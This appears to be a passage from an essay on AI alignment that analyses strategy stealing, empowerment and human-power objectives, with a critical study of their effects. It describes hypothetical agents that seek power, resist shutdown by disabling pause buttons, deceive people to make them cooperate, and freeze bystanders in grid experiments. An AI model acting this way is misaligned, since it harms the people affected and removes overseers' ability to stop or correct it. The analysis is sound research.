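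The investor has control because courts, auditors and banks will enforce the claim. The list's author expects that property rights will not protect human influence by default, and complains that many existing models assume they will. If AI systems come to run the courts, banks and police, an ownership certificate will protect people only as far as those systems enforce it.

A person could test their control by asking for something back. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses this test to distinguish an honest investment fund, which returns the money on request, from a Ponzi scheme, which refuses. But a Ponzi scheme will usually honour small withdrawals for as long as it can, so an agent that returned a tenth of the laboratory's money on request might still refuse to return all of it. The laboratory would also need records the agent couldn't alter and a way to take back the assets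 without its cooperation.

Other AI systems could help people check plans they couldn't follow themselves. A participant in the discussion, riceissa, distinguished plans that people can understand from plans that they can only evaluate. The director might never understand why the agent wanted to buy a particular mine, but she could ask several AI assistants to look for problems and report how good the purchase seemed. The agent could then use strategies she doesn't understand. This check protects her only if the assistants are honest and don't all make the same mistake, so she has to replace some of the understanding she gives up with trust in them.

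Dai also notes that resources include useful technologies, strategic locations and reputations. These differ in how easily people can take them over. The director can move money to another agent in a day. But if the agent's influence consists of its own skill at negotiating and the trust of suppliers who deal only with it, she can direct the agent and switch it off, but she loses the influence when she switches it off. The staff whose agent alone knew how the experiments fitted together would face the same difficulty. The laboratory could reduce the problem by requiring the agent to hold its gains in forms that another agent or a person could use, such as money, documented methods and contracts in the laboratory's name, even if the agent could grow faster by relying on its own connections.

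## Making the protection of people's options part of the agent's aim

People could give an agent a reason to leave options with them from the start, instead of having it hold influence for them. In 2025 the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell argued that agents have such a reason whenever they pursue something as a means to an end.

### The considerate chef

Suppose someone wants to bake a chocolate cake and will never care about anything else. They lose nothing if the oven melts once the cake is done. Now suppose a customer has ordered the cake from a chef whose final goal is a restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so there is option value in not wasting ingredients or damaging tools. Other chefs are cooking other dishes, so this chef also puts the eggs back where the others will look for them.

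Wentworth and Lorell conclude that instrumental goals come with implicit constraints against making other subgoals harder to achieve. In a restaurant kitchen, clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every dish. A baker who cared only about one cake might take them all, but the restaurant's chef has reason to keep them free for whoever needs them next.

So far the chef is considerate only towards people who share the same final goal, and might still harm a taxi driver in another city. To extend this consideration to other people, Wentworth and Lorell rely on instrumental convergence. If a few resources are useful for almost any goal, an agent that never interfered with anyone's access to them would rarely interfere with anyone's plans. They suggest building an agent whose highest goals are all of this considerate kind, with no final goal above them.

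Max Harms, who also works on corrigibility, accepted that an agent has reason to build helpers it can stop and redirect. He rejected extending this reasoning to strangers, because the chefs cooperate only as long as they want the same thing. He predicted that an agent with no final goal would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, and asked why it would let anyone else use the resources it had gathered.

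Wentworth replied that the constraints would govern how the agent pursued every subgoal. The agent would build batteries on that scale only if doing so did not harm other plans for a wide variety of final goals, and it would leave the batteries where others could easily use them. He later accepted a comparison with property rights, as long as agents with many different goals would have reason to respect those rights.

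Harms found the idea useful but doubted that constraints would be enough. Loose constraints leave loopholes, and any tight enough to close them would probably paralyse the agent. A corrigible agent can ask the person it works for when it is unsure, but Wentworth and Lorell's agent needn't work for anyone. Another participant pointed out that good plans often make subgoals harder for a while, as when a restaurant closes for renovation.

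Wentworth's reply also leaves open whose plans count. Breathable air is nearly useless across all possible final goals, and oxygen is a nuisance for a machine because it corrodes metal. Constraints that protect what most goals require could therefore leave out much of what people need. To protect people in particular, designers have to mention them in the agent's objective, and they need some measure of what people can do.

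### Empowerment

The oldest such measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined in 2005 as the most information an agent's actions can carry about the states that follow:

empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)]

H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state S′ before anyone knows the action A, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum covers every way of choosing among the actions, including at random. Information theorists call this quantity the channel capacity, because it is also how much someone could communicate to an observer by acting.

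Suppose an agent has k actions and each leads with certainty to a different outcome. Uncertainty about the outcome is greatest, at log₂ k bits, when the agent picks each action with probability 1/k. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so empowerment is log₂ k bits, which is 0 bits with one outcome, 1 bit with two and 2 bits with four. Empowerment is lower when actions are unreliable. If each of two buttons produces the other one's result a fifth of the time, empowerment is only 0.28 bits.

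Information can also raise empowerment. In a small maze described in *Active Inference* (2026), an agent starts with 1 bit of empowerment because it can't tell apart the results of going left and going right. After it reads a cue, its three actions lead to three distinct states, which raises its empowerment to 1.585 bits, compared with zero in a trap.

An agent that maximized its own empowerment would want power as a final goal. Shutdown would leave it with one possible outcome, which is 0 bits of empowerment. Each doubling of the number of outcomes would add a bit, so the agent would always gain from more equipment. The electrolyte agent has no use for a second cluster once its search is finished, but an empowerment maximizer would still have a use for one.

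Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that a perfectly rational reward maximizer would also behave like this. They start from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but a version called Self-AIXI approximates it by learning to predict its own actions. They show that a term measuring the gap between Self-AIXI's learned policy and the best policy also appears in a standard approximation of empowerment. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the approximation of empowerment reaches its maximum. They conclude that such agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward.

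The equation does not fully support that conclusion. Once the gap has closed, the approximation equals the agent's actual empowerment, which may be high or low. For example, a prisoner who had learned the best possible policy for life in a locked cell would have closed the gap but would still have little empowerment. The argument is much stronger for an agent whose designers add its empowerment to its reward, for example to encourage exploration. As Hayashi and Takahashi point out, that agent will choose the region where it has more control even if both regions offer the same immediate reward.

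### Applying the measure to people

If designers tell the agent to maximize a person's empowerment, the same incentive gives it reason to expand that person's options, for example by unlocking doors, mending tools and moving out of the way. It doesn't need to know what the person wants, just as an agent gathering flexible influence doesn't. And it has no reason to keep a resource that would give the person more options if they held it themselves.

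But empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, including ones nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person might have any of four goals and has three steps in which to act. A robot can make one of two interfaces work. The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8, or 512, possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the person reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none of them. This makes only 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits, so a robot that maximizes empowerment chooses the switches.

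Measures based only on information also can't detect swapped controls. In another of the paper's examples, a person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time. If someone swaps the wiring, the interface delivers the other goal 90 per cent of the time. An observer can still learn 0.9 bits about the person's goal from the outcome, but the person never gets what they want. This assumes the person doesn't notice the swap and press the other button.

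Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that if a person can reliably attain each of several separate goals, their empowerment can't be low. But high empowerment guarantees nothing about attaining goals, so an agent meant to protect people's options should directly count the goals they can attain.

### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build such a measure in stages. A goal is a set of states in which something the person might want is true. For each goal g, the agent estimates how well the person could attain it from state s if they tried:

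C(s, g) = 1 if g is already true in s; otherwise γ × the expected value of C in the next state

If the process ends before the person reaches the goal, C is 0, so C is the probability of success, discounted for delay. For example, if the laboratory's director could certainly have a prototype in ten weeks and γ is 0.99 a week, C is about 0.90. The agent estimates C using a model of how the person would act for each goal, including their mistakes and their beliefs about what others will do. The agent never tries to work out which goal the person actually has.

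The person's individual power, in bits, is:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum covers all the goals on the list. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from seven conditions. Two of the conditions are that adding an unattainable goal changes nothing and that the bits from independent choices add up. The exponent ζ must be above 1, which favours reliable options, and they suggest 2.

A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. If they instead choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results in total, they can attain each result with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is then 4 × (1/2)² = 1, so their power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

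### Two people

An agent that affects several people needs a rule for combining their power. Heitzig and Potham use:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s))

The sum is over people, and ξ sets how much the rule favours the least powerful. For example, when ξ = 1, if Ana can attain any one of *a* goals and Ben any one of *b*, then P = −log₂(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

| Arrangement | Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Their bits added together | P |
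|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.000 |
| Ben gains two | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 0.415 |
| Each gains one | 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 0.585 |
| Ben gains 1,022 | 2 | 1,024 | 11.0 | 0.997 |
| Ben gains 1,022 and Ana loses one | 1 | 1,024 | 10.0 | −0.001 |

An agent that added up Ana's and Ben's bits would take away Ana's last choice to give Ben a thousand more goals. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule, this trade leaves P slightly below its starting point, and no gain for Ben could make up for Ana's loss. They chose the rule partly for this reason and compare it to the idea of minimal individual rights.

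The protection weakens as more people benefit. If a third person also starts with two goals, the agent would take Ana's last choice if doing so gave each of the other two more than four goals. To protect her against any gain to k other people who start with one bit each, ξ must be at least log₂(k + 1), which is about 20 for a million people. With ξ that high, the agent would give almost no weight to anyone except the least powerful.

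The agent then looks ahead, using:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηP(sₜ)))^ρ]

The sum runs over future times t and gives later ones less weight. The parameter η penalizes periods of low human power especially heavily, and ρ makes the agent avoid uncertain prospects. The agent picks better actions more often but doesn't always pick the best. If its degree of maximization, β, is 5, it will choose an action 32 times as often as one that is worth a bit less to people's long-term power. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximization because the measure almost certainly misses some important aspect of power, and an agent that fully maximized the measure could do great damage to that aspect.

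These formulas don't include the agent's own power, so the agent has reason to gather resources or stay switched on only to the extent that doing so affects what people can attain.

### What such an agent would do

Designers would welcome some of the predicted behaviour. The agent would make binding commitments about how it will respond to instructions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually share a resource equally between two people.

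It would also avoid offering too many choices. Suppose β_h measures how reliably a diner picks the dish they want from a menu. The best number of dishes is about (e^β_h − 1)/(ζ − 1), which is 19 if β_h is 3 and ζ is 2. A diner would get the dish they wanted from that menu only about 53 per cent of the time, and with ζ at 2 the figure stays close to half however reliable the diner is. Designers who wanted people to get what they want nine times in ten would need ζ to be about 10, which would shorten the menu to two dishes.

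The agent would ask for confirmation before acting on an order it couldn't reverse. If a person presses the wrong button 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99, an agent that obeys at once leaves the person with a capability of 0.891 for each of two goals. Asking for one confirmation raises this to 0.964. Asking for a second lowers it to 0.958, because of the added delay and extra chances for error. A moderate rate of human mistakes therefore gives this agent a reason to check with people, whereas mistakes in the off-switch game gave the agent a reason to bypass them.

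Pausing the agent is more troublesome. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. A working pause button gives the person one more bit, since they can choose whether the agent runs, but they lose ten bits whenever they use it. With a discount factor of 0.99, Heitzig and Potham find that the agent will leave the button working if the chance of someone using it at each step is below about 1 in 11. The agent will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because the person's loss of power would be permanent.

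The true threshold may be far lower. The appendix calculates the penalty for lost power by raising the number of bits to an exponent, but the formula for L makes the penalty exponential in bits. With the exponential penalty, and ξ and η both set to 1, the agent disables the pause button if the chance of someone using it is above about 0.1 per cent. This lower figure fits the units better, since a person who loses ten bits keeps only about a thousandth of their attainable goals.

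With either figure, people keep the pause button only as long as they rarely want to use it, and the more helpful the agent believes it is, the less pausing it will tolerate. Heitzig and Potham reply that the agent would refuse a pause only when refusing increased human power by their measure, so it isn't clear that this is undesirable. But the agent judges this using its own model of the world. If that model exaggerates how much people depend on the agent, they will be unable to pause it when they most need to. Carey's agent with a programming error ignored its shutdown instruction for a similar reason.

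The agent might also deceive people. Suppose two departments will each share their equipment only if they expect the other to do so. The agent could help both attain more goals by telling each that the other has already agreed. Heitzig and Potham expect such manipulation where accurate beliefs about one another would leave people worse off. They suggest penalizing the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the agent's own model predicts. Without this or a similar addition, the objective protects people's understanding only when that understanding helps them attain other goals.

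Finally, the agent could become much more powerful than the people it serves. Even if it shares all its research, some of the results may be too complicated for anyone else to use. Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether this is a problem if people's power is rising too. It may be, because their measure of people's power includes options that exist only if the agent cooperates. A director who could get any of a thousand things done by asking the agent would have about ten bits of power, even if she could do none of them without it. Heitzig and Potham propose making the agent assume a small chance that it will break down or start working against people, which would give it a reason to keep them from depending on it.

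The measure also depends heavily on which goals are listed, as Heitzig and Potham acknowledge. If the list contained a thousand shades of paint and one entry for stopping the agent, a person who could attain every goal would lose only 0.0014 bits if they could no longer stop the agent. As one alternative, they suggest treating every possible state as a goal, but then the level of detail in the agent's model determines what counts most. They also describe a more limited use of the measure, in which the agent assists its user in some ordinary way but may take only actions that aren't expected to reduce human power in the long run.

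### Assistants trained to empower people

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), the first version of this work, reports a small experiment. A simulated person on a grid wanted to reach a square behind a locked door but couldn't open it. The robot didn't know this goal and learned only to increase the person's power, with every open square treated as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This shows that the objective alone can lead to useful help. The test had only one person and no pause button, so it couldn't show how the agent handles the harder cases.

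Other researchers have trained assistants on versions of the older information measure. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) rewards an assistant when the person's actions have more effect on what happens later. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. Coding assistants often begin well but continue past the point where the programmer had something else in mind.

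The only data the method needs is existing programs. It picks a random point in a program and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant to write the longest stretch whose probability stays above a threshold. The assistant stops there, so it fills in the obvious part and leaves the next real decision to the programmer.

In simulations, a language model playing the programmer solved more than twice as many problems with one of these assistants as with the best alternative. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people each try two assistants without knowing which was which.

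| | Trained to stop at decisions | Ordinary model, suggestions capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Participants who would prefer to use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The participants worked on short competition problems, and the study measured which assistant they liked, not how much control they had, and the two are only loosely connected. The method also treats predictable lines of code as unimportant. A line that deletes the raw data after an analysis may be highly predictable, but the laboratory's staff would still want to decide that themselves.

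Effective empowerment, the measure behind the method, has a weakness because it uses the actions a person is likely to take instead of the maximum over everything they could do. *Active Inference* notes that an agent certain to go for the cheese in a maze would always score 0 on a measure of this kind, however many other routes were open to it. Ellis and colleagues also warn that someone could train an assistant to empower itself instead of its user and so create a general power-seeker.

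In ordinary use, people can also like assistant behaviour that leaves them with less control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) presents large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants have a meaningful potential to disempower users. It suggests that training assistants for short-term satisfaction may unintentionally teach them to undermine people's longer-term empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose monitoring this by comparing how often users achieve their goals with how often they would have done so by chance. They recommend this comparison as a measurement, not as a training target.

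### When helping one person weakens another

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the bystander study mentioned earlier, measured how often helping a user disempowers a bystander. The user and bystander each walked towards their own goals on randomly generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. The researchers trained one kind of assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They checked whether the bystander had less empowerment with these assistants than with one that acted at random.

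| What the assistant could do | Bystander weakened: empowering the user | Bystander weakened: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure covers 100 grids. Some assistants blocked a corridor or stood on the bystander's goal. Assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander did so in almost every grid, probably because the bystander's movements got in the user's way. The empowering assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander, because their calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Greater capability therefore led to more harm from the assistants that inferred the user's goal, but less from the empowering ones.

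Some of these cases are milder than they sound. In one grid the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. The bystander counts as weakened because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident. The simulated people also couldn't object or change their behaviour, whereas real bystanders would.

Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 grids where the original assistant had weakened the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. Adding the two together would also lead an agent to take Ana's last choice to benefit Ben. Heitzig and Potham's rule would protect a trapped bystander more strongly, but it would probably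 hinder the user more, which a company selling a personal assistant may not want for its customers.
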